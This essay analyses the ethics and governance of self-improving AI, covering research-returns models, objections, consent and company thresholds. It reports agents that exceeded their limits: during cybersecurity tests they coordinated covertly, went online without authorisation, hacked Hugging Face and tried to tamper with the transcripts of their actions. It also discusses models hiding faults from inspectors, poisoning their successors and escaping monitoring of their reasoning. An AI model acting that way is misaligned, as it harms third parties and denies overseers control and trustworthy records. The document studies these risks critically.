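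Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophers have not adequately supported growth assumptions like this one. The example of Turing seems weak. It shows that a cleverer designer can make something that others cannot, but an intelligence explosion needs the gains to continue for many generations, and the computer did not then design a machine that surpassed it by as much.

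Thorstad also cites evidence of diminishing returns. According to *Summary*, an online outline of his paper, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a circuit grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This is good evidence against a simple link between hardware and intelligence, but the conclusion depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Chalmers conceded that measuring intelligence on a different scale can make the explosion disappear.

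Chalmers also showed that the argument still works if intelligence is replaced with an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities grow along with it. He found such growth more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he doubted that wisdom would keep up with intelligence. An AI company could therefore get an explosion in programming ability without a similar improvement in its systems' judgement.

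### Returns to research effort

Economists avoid some of these problems by asking how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. They call the answer r, the returns to research effort. (Ord's r is a different quantity, an exponent, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and software that is twice as capable does twice as much research each month. Suppose r is 2, meaning that each doubling of total research doubles capability twice. Capability then doubles once each time total research grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling of capability takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the software does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long.

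If r is 0.5, total research must grow fourfold for capability to double. Each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so even with twice as large a workforce, it takes twice as long.

If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months |
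|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 12, 13.8, 15.9, 18.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real process can do this, so the model must break down at some point. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because friction usually bends such curves into an S shape. Nobody knows where growth would level off. It could be well below human ability or far above it.

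Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The best data come from computer chess, for which Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 in 2024, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so even the best data don't settle whether r exceeds 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that reports this figure, calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for an explosion anyway. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a value of about 1.25 for software across several fields from the same 2024 study. It allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in the parameter it derives from this value.

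Newer estimates of r are higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Pachocki, Clark and Clune, cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

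But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it might well prevent an explosion. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1 if extra researchers can easily make up for the shortage. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in the model that Cotra used, r has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then be too low, assuming they measure the returns to labour and computing power together. If researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, an explosion is possible only under conditions where a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one.

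Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments.

Tasks that only people can do are another obstacle, because running more copies of an AI system doesn't help when they are all waiting for a person. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion happens only if the returns are above 1 for the slower of two rates: how fast the effective computing power for research grows, and how fast the shrinking share of human-only tasks stops holding research back.

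METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't show what r is, because automating more of the work would speed up research for a while even if r were below 1. An explosion is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to one were motivational, such as a decision not to build the next system, so it matters what people ought to decide.

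### Reasons to hold back

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) that AGI research is unethical. He compared it with human cloning and experiments that harm their subjects, which governments already ban or restrict. He accepted narrow AI, such as a program that sorts mail, but argued that an AGI could improve itself and outcompete people at everything, which might lead to human extinction. It might also be conscious, in which case experimenting on it could be cruel. He wanted experts to review research proposals and restrict those that might lead to uncontrolled AGI, with an exception for safety work.

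Yampolskiy's line between narrow and general AI was easier to draw in 2013. Companies now build coding agents on general-purpose models, so the same training run can produce an office tool and an early version of an automated researcher. His argument also moves quickly from competition to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence for each step toward extinction, including why people would fail to intervene and why no survivors could recover. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to review such research, but a weaker reason to forbid all of it.

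Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected instead to full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they ranked agents by how much control people give up to them. The highest level is an agent that can write and run new code without human constraints. They argued that the risk to people rises with each level, and cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. They did not object to agents that leave people in control.

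Their argument doesn't depend on r. An agent that never improved itself could still do great harm if nobody could stop it, so showing that an explosion is impossible would not refute it.

An example occurred in July 2026 at their own company, OpenAI, which had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues write that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Pachocki notes that the agents did keep to one limit, since they didn't try to manipulate people.

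This supports Mitchell and her colleagues' claim that giving up control is dangerous, but it also shows a difficulty with their proposed ban on fully autonomous agents. OpenAI had limited these agents and could have said in good faith that they were not fully autonomous. A ban would have to require limits that hold when an agent tries to get around them.

Self-improvement adds the danger that small faults build up. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation is 95.1% accurate after 50 generations and about 60.6% after 500, because each generation multiplies the accuracy by 0.999.

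Clark meant this as an illustration, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats each generation's faults as independent and assumes nobody corrects them. If inspectors caught nine faults in ten, the figure after 500 generations would be about 95%. If each generation needed a three-month training run, 500 generations would take 125 years, although an agent could rewrite its harness that many times much sooner.

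But the assumption of independence could also make the calculation too optimistic. A misaligned system might hide its faults from inspectors or, as Chan and colleagues warn, deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. People may also get worse at inspecting as they do less of the work. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic acknowledges that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. Clark's numbers therefore illustrate a problem rather than forecast an outcome, but that problem is probably the best reason to treat self-improvement differently from other uses of AI.

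### Testing the reasons to go ahead

Faster medical and scientific research could save a great many lives, so delay would harm people too. But Chan and colleagues describe the benefits of an intelligence explosion largely as ones that slower progress would also help deliver eventually. If so, the main advantage of an explosion is that people would get those benefits sooner.

A rough calculation shows how much risk the benefits of self-improving AI could justify. Suppose it would bring a treatment ten years earlier, and the treatment saves a million lives a year. That would save 10 million lives, which equals the expected loss from an added 1-in-800 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Even if the technology prevented 50 million deaths a year over those ten years, most of the deaths in the world, an added risk of about 6% would cancel the gain.

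The acceptable risk would be much smaller if we counted future generations, and larger if AI prevented some other catastrophe, which may be what Good had in mind when he connected the machine with human survival. Medicine would also speed up less than AI research because, as Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The benefits are an excellent reason to use AI in medicine, but they justify racing to build self-improving AI only if the added risk is very small.

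In April 2026, Claude agents did very well at automated research on one alignment problem. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, refusing that help could leave people without such a theory.

Automating alignment research raises Good's condition again, because people would be asking a machine how to control machines. They wouldn't have to trust it completely, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. But while the Claude agents had a score to aim for, there is no comparable score for whether a system would behave well unobserved. AI can therefore help most with the parts of alignment that people know how to check. This is a reason to automate alignment research, but not necessarily research that makes models more capable. OpenAI says it cannot assume that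 alignment will keep pace.

One argument for pursuing self-improvement is that attackers will use AI whether or not careful companies do, and defenders with much weaker systems would be at a disadvantage. This argument is most convincing for computer security, where software can carry out both attack and defence quickly. It is less convincing for biology. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

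Some defensive work doesn't need a smarter model. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck then moved from finding the flaws to patching them quickly enough. Pachocki describes a narrow window for securing critical systems with "the best available models", which is an argument for using existing models. New models would be necessary if attackers got better ones, so the defensive case for building them depends on what attackers can do.

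Anthropic argues that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. The argument predates the company. When Chalmers discussed his paper with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

The argument that a careful company should stay ahead of its rivals holds only if the rivals will continue anyway and are less careful. Being ahead must also let the careful company reduce the danger, for example by developing better safety methods that others adopt, and its participation must not speed up the rivals enough to cancel the benefit. Every company can easily believe that its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. The attack on Hugging Face came from the agents of a company that gives safety as a reason for its work.

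At most, this argument justifies keeping up with careless rivals, not getting as far ahead of them as possible. It also gives a company a reason to work toward a verifiable agreement to stop. Anthropic accepts this but notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable is weaker still. It can be wrong to help bring about something inevitable, and the claim becomes more likely to come true each time a talented researcher acts on it. A company's wish to stay at the frontier is an ordinary commercial motive, and has moral weight only if the company does some good there that others wouldn't.

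### Is Pachocki's argument circular?

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. This seems to conflict with his belief that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

In Fortune, Kahn called the first claim circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. He also found it somewhat contradictory for Pachocki to endorse a slowdown.

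The argument isn't logically circular, since it doesn't assume its own conclusion. Police forces reason the same way when they buy better equipment because criminals have it. In practice, though, if each laboratory trains a smarter model to defend against the others' models, and those models sometimes escape or fall into the wrong hands, each round of defence adds to the threat that justifies the next. Kahn is right that Pachocki doesn't explain how this would end.

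The charge of contradiction is less fair, because a developer can have good reason to train models quickly and still be wrong to train them as fast as possible. Pachocki writes that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He wants confidence in safety to limit scaling, and mandatory safety standards to enforce that limit.

Kahn also combines two arguments that Pachocki makes separately. Pachocki justifies smarter models on grounds of defence, but he focuses research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company could accept the defence argument and still have people do most of the research.

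The main weakness in Pachocki's argument is that it leaves the pace undefined. He gives no date for "much longer" and no measure of how much confidence in monitoring is enough. He reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. By his own standard, that is a reason to slow down, though it leaves open by how much.

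### Objections to the goal and objections to the speed

Some objections to self-improvement would disappear if it happened slowly enough. A simple way to separate these from the rest is to imagine that each new generation of AI took ten years to build.

Slower progress would mostly resolve the worry about vaccines, because factories and hospitals would have time to prepare, and the worry that AI will change the economy faster than governments can respond. Mitchell and her colleagues' objection would remain, since an agent beyond human control would be no safer if it took ten years to build. Yampolskiy's concern about conscious machines would remain too. These last two are objections to the goal rather than the speed, or at least to a version of the goal in which people give up control.

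Ten years would allow thorough inspection for compounding faults, but only if people knew how to inspect for them. Otherwise, the faults would still build up, but more slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. This gap may widen because capability grows quickly or because control hardly grows at all, so slowing down closes it only if people use the time to improve control.

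The 20 interviewees who ranked automated AI research among the worst risks could have meant either kind of objection, and the two require different evidence.

People who object to the speed should worry less if r turns out to be well below 1, or if experiments on small models can't replace experiments on large ones. Evidence of a high r, with no sign of a bottleneck, should make supporters of rapid progress more cautious, since they would have less time to notice a mistake. According to Chan and colleagues, finding out would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research.

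None of this should change the mind of someone who objects to the goal. That person would need evidence that alignment lasts through many generations of successors, including when the systems believe no one is watching. Researchers could plant a known fault in a small model, let it build a series of successors, and see whether inspectors who didn't know about the fault could find it. If they found it reliably, even as the models became more capable than the inspectors, the case against the goal would be much weaker.

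The same experiment could count against the supporters. If the inspectors kept missing the fault, companies could no longer reasonably expect automated research to make its own products safe. The argument from defence would be much weaker if existing models proved good enough to protect important systems. The argument about careless rivals would no longer hold if those rivals agreed to limits that others could verify.

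## Who decides, who benefits and who bears the cost

A company that kept a self-improving AI under perfect control could still treat people unjustly, by taking large risks on their behalf without asking them or by keeping most of the gains. Some ethicists go further and think AGI is a bad goal for researchers.

### Gebru and Torres on where the goal came from

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known argument of this kind. They asked why so many AI organisations treat AGI as an obvious thing to build, and attributed this to seven overlapping movements and beliefs, which they call TESCREAL after their initials.

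Torres explains the seven movements in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a conversation with Gebru. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, and Cosmists add plans to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself recursively until it far surpasses humanity. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible. Longtermists, as Torres describes them, hold that an action's value depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future.

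Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. They think the old prejudices survive too. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, mentions a preoccupation with IQ and support for an author known for scientific racism. Gebru found the link especially direct in the case of Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog. She says he wants AGI in order to create "post-humans".

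An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true or worth pursuing. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation into statistics, and people don't distrust correlation for that reason. This history also leaves out many people who wanted machines to program themselves, including Turing, who hoped to save programming labour, and Nivel and Thórisson, who wanted a rover that could cope with surprises.

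Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these beliefs, but argue that the beliefs still drive the race, partly because billionaires who hold them have funded much of it. But greed would explain much of the same spending, even without these beliefs. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

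Brennan makes a different objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which is that Torres tends to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths. Brennan still finds the label useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections.

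Torres worries most about longtermist arithmetic. One estimate puts the number of possible future people at 10⁵⁸, compared with 1.3 billion people living in poverty today. If every possible person counts equally, improving their chance of existing by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth 10 billion lives, and almost any harm to people alive now looks small by comparison.

Brennan replies that people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities like this, because they think the danger is large and close. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That implies an expected loss of more than 800 million people who are already alive, so anyone who believes the figure should be alarmed whether or not they care about the far future. Brennan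 concludes that the real dispute is about facts, which seems mostly right, although values still affect how much risk is acceptable.

### Can anyone test a system that is for everything?

Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of their claims about eugenics, that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The quotation is from the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted.

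An engineer who designs a lift knows roughly how many people will ride in it, so she can meaningfully test it with a heavier load. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that a system has no normal operating conditions if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act "in any environment". Nobody can then say which tests it should pass or which uses it is unfit for.

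The obvious reply is to test AGI one task at a time. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares AGI to a word processor, which handles some tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring somebody, and says AGI would handle a broader set. Pharmacists could test a general model on questions about medicines, and a regulator could approve it only for those questions. Epoch AI did something similar when it tried models on 11 of its own regular tasks.

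This reply works well for a company that uses a model only where someone has tested it, but less well for a product that anybody can use for anything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite work showing that "holistic" benchmarks tend to be collections of separate tasks, which don't always match what users need. Tasks can also be combined. Someone who had approved a model for 1,000 tasks would still have 499,500 pairs of tasks to consider, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by combining several abilities. If the system rewrites itself, the old test results may not apply to the new version.

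An automated AI researcher has a more definite job than AGI does, so OpenAI can check whether it runs an experiment correctly. But it produces another general system, and a perfect score on research tasks would not show that that system was safe to use.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, Gebru concludes that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice" and that developers should build "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead. She added, "We build what we want to build", which is also a fair answer to people who call self-improving AI inevitable. Calling the practice "inherently" unsafe goes too far, though, because a company can restrict a general system to the uses it has tested.

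### A bad goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, among them Margaret Mitchell, argue that AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on. They describe six ways in which this happens:

- People use the same word for different things and think they agree. OpenAI's public definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, which is a long way from a profit figure in a contract.
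- Vague goals lead to bad experiments. If nobody has specified what "imagination" in a model would look like, a researcher can run an experiment first and decide afterwards that it was evidence of imagination.
- Researchers present choices about values as technical ones. Any definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
- Luck and incentives select the goals. Researchers chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation, even when the benchmark is a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.
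- "Generality" becomes an excuse to put off decisions about what a system is for. The word has at least eight meanings in machine learning, and most papers that depend on it never define it.
- Other people get shut out. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies do, and developers who expect a model to replace the experts in a field may see little reason to consult them.

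Most of these problems are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI. Researchers working on narrower tasks, such as translation or image recognition, also chased benchmark scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the enthusiasm for AGI makes these problems worse, which is plausible, but they don't try to measure the effect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field adopt many specific goals instead of one general one, and let more kinds of people help choose them. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. Meredith Morris and colleagues, for example, proposed levels of AGI like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that AGI appeals as a goal mostly because it unifies the field, which is what they object to. They add that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that no definition can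 remove them.

One proposal is that if the field must have a single goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This seems unlikely to help, because it rules out very little. In the 2020 survey of AGI projects, 38 of the 72 already said that they wanted to benefit humanity.

A stronger reply is that general systems keep reaching specific goals. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased general model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. But mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly, and they can check a proof. Specific goals may therefore be what makes general systems useful, which is partly Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' point.

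OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher meets their standard of specificity fairly well, since it describes a job and sets a date, but it falls far short of their standard of inclusion because OpenAI chose the goal without involving anyone else.

### Choosing for everyone

AGI has become a political goal as well as a technical one, without a vote by any electorate. At the White House launch of the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, SoftBank head Masayoshi Son told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*.

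The argument from consent is that people shouldn't expose others to a serious risk without their agreement, at least when the others can't avoid it. Unlike a patient offered an experimental drug, people can't opt out of living in a world with self-improving AI. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, a few companies are taking a very serious risk with the lives of eight billion people who have not agreed to it.

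Taken literally, a requirement for consent would give everyone on Earth a veto, which would have ruled out aviation. People waiting for a cure could also complain that a ban harms them without their consent. The argument therefore can't require each person to agree, but it does support making the decision through a procedure that people have reason to accept even when they lose, rather than in a company's board meeting.

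Elected governments are usually expected to decide, but their decisions also affect people who cannot vote for them. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios, "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". Kenyans and Indians had no vote in choosing his government. And if every government reasons like Bessent, the AI race can continue even if most people in every country would prefer it to stop.

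Americans seem to want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, discusses a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

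These are large majorities, but neither figure measures opposition to self-improving AI itself. The polls are much better evidence that the public has not agreed to let companies go as fast as they can than that it would forbid the goal of building self-improving AI.

### What would count as democratic governance?

OpenAI accepts much of the argument from consent. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that AGI "must be democratically governed" if it is to benefit all of humanity, and that the decision whether to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

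OpenAI did not specify what would satisfy this. Publishing data about its progress helps to inform people, which any democratic choice requires, but readers of OpenAI's website can't change what the company does. The conversations that Anthropic has promised to organise with policymakers, researchers and civil society have the same limit. Consulting people is worthwhile, but it doesn't let them govern a company that chooses whom to consult and keeps the final decision.

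At a minimum, some public body would need the power to refuse. It would need information that the company hadn't selected, and it would need to decide before the step became hard to reverse. OpenAI's phrase "people everywhere" also suggests that one country's legislature would not be enough. (A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence set a similar condition, that the ban should stay until there was strong public support for lifting it.)

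OpenAI falls far short of this standard. It set a date of March 2028 for its automated researcher before any public body had considered whether it should build one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also accuses it of working against such control, pointing out that it had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can oppose a badly written bill and still believe in democratic oversight, and OpenAI does want a legal duty to track its progress. But an outside audit is one of the few ways a legislature can get information that the company hasn't chosen.

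### Handing decisions to AI

A public could also vote to let AI decide. Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI then said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

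Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

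Amodei's distinction is sensible, but automated AI research doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. Choosing which training data to keep is a task, but it starts to resemble governing if the choice shapes what the next model values and a billion people then rely on that model for advice. Engineers could hand over power gradually by approving one reasonable change after another.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. This seems to include Amodei's car, which makes decisions about life too fast for a human to supervise. Human oversight of the car would have to mean setting its rules, watching its record and being able to take it off the road.

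The Pope also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. In the pharmacy case, a company could then blame the coding agent and leave the injured man to sue a defendant with no money and no fear of punishment. His warning is about how people would use the idea, and it leaves open whether an AI could ever deserve rights. He thought many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, and that the world mostly lacked institutions to apply them, especially international ones.

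### Whoever gets there first

Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain a lead nobody could overcome.

Whether such a lead grows depends on r, the number of times capability doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with AI doing all the research and one company always six months behind the other. The leader's first doubling takes 12 months.

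| r | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage after four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as capable | 1.03 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |

If r is low, the follower nearly catches up in capability while staying six months behind. If r is high, the capability gap keeps growing even though the lag is still six months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r, so it is unclear which row applies. Real rivals can also close a gap by hiring the leader's staff or copying its ideas, and a leader can widen it by buying up chips.

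The leader might also keep its best system for itself, as companies already do to some extent. The model that solved the Millennium Prize problem was more powerful than Astra, which OpenAI had released days earlier. Delaying a release can be a sensible precaution, but it also means that the public debates a less powerful model than the one the company is using. OpenAI expects automated research to make intelligence cheap for people worldwide, and it may well do so. But people who can rent a very capable model cheaply still have no influence over the company that owns a better one.

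Concentrated power would be more dangerous if its holders needed fewer people. Anthropic imagines a future in which a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and warns that the same efficiency could serve authoritarian surveillance of whole populations. Governments and companies have always needed staff to carry out terrible plans, and staff can refuse, leak documents or leave. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". An organisation that used obedient AI agents instead of staff would have fewer people who could refuse, leak or resign.

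A badly enforced pause wouldn't solve this problem, because, as Anthropic points out, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### The people who do the work

Gebru thinks talk of a future utopia distracts from the people AI companies are harming now. She mentions Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said that five months of the work affected his mental state so badly that he lost his family. She also objects to companies taking artists' work as training data and then selling tools that compete with them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute she founded, more generally criticizes building systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power" while using the language of safety.

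Pursuing AGI doesn't require a company to mistreat its contractors, who could be treated just as badly by a company that sold only narrow chatbots. The goal makes the problem worse mainly because a system meant to do everything needs enormous amounts of data, and its makers are less likely to know what the data contain. The Kenyan workers and the artists both bear some of the technology's harms and have almost no say in it.

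The researchers who build these systems are far better paid, but automation is changing their work too. In remarks from internal discussions that Anthropic published, one employee recalled that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans". Asking a colleague for help with a script created a small debt and made the two people slightly more aware of each other. Claude is faster and creates no such debt, but the employee described each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

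Another employee felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", because everything was automated and better than they would ever be. On days when everything broke, they realised they had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third, who had not written any code for about five months, called the change "a crazy adventure". Anthropic chose which remarks to print, so we can't tell from them how common these feelings are.

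OpenAI has noticed something similar but doesn't describe it as a loss. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for getting technical help from other teams, and as far as the company knows, the requests haven't moved to another channel run by people. OpenAI takes this as evidence that agents are good at fixing broken experiments. It probably also means that its researchers talk to one another less.

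This also matters to people outside the companies. Anthropic expects its staff to move from writing code to reviewing it, and eventually to overseeing a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Someone who has lost track of the work is poorly placed to notice when the lab goes wrong. Colleagues who used to help each other with scripts also learned about each other's work and might have spotted something odd. A company could keep some of this shared knowledge by having people occasionally debug together, even when an agent would be quicker, but a company that believes it is in a race will struggle to spare the time.

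## Codes of ethics, red lines and laws on self-improving AI

Scientists, companies and governments have all written rules that bear on self-improving AI. The scientists' rules bind almost nobody, and companies wrote the most detailed thresholds for themselves. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some developers to assess their risks, but none of them prohibits an AI system from improving itself.

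### Norms for scientists and engineers

Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles is an early rule on self-improving AI. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, if this could rapidly increase their quality or number. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the principles after a conference in California in January 2017. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution created no legal duties.

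The principle permits self-improving AI and does not define "strict". It also covers only systems designed to improve themselves, so it would not cover a laboratory where ordinary coding agents gradually take over the research, even though the result could be the same.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under section 2.5, a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted must be reassessed frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The passage is about machine learning in general, but it applies very well to a program that rewrites itself.

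ACM can discipline or even expel members who break the code. This is a mild threat because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to work. The clause also depends on deployment, so it might not cover an automated AI researcher that works only inside the company that built it.

### What counts as explicit approval

A group of scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 set a much stricter limit. In their statement, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others ruled out AI that copies itself or makes itself more capable "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers AI systems that create new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement is not binding, but leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on it.

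Existing systems already cross this line if it is taken literally. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own harness for 80 rounds without a person approving each change. Its developers could reply that they had approved the experiment, but if approving the start of a process is enough, a company could approve an automated researcher once and let it build successors for a year.

Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't work well either, because agents write code faster than people can review it. The engineer in the pharmacy case had 60 changes a day to review and time to read 18. She could have given explicit approval to all 60 without reading any of them.

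A workable rule would need to specify what a person approves and what she must know first. For example, a named person could approve each training run for a new model after seeing test results from people who didn't build it. Companies train new models far less often than they change code, so she would have time to think. However, the rule would not cover improvements to the harness between training runs, which can happen very quickly.

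In the Beijing wording, the requirement for human "assistance" may be more useful than the requirement for approval. Approval can become a single click, but an AI that needs human assistance cannot finish improving itself if people stop helping. Unfortunately, the assistance requirement also conflicts most directly with the goal of automating AI research.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

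OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's is in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise. Google DeepMind's thresholds below come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
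| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
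| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Even stronger security, and the same kind of review |
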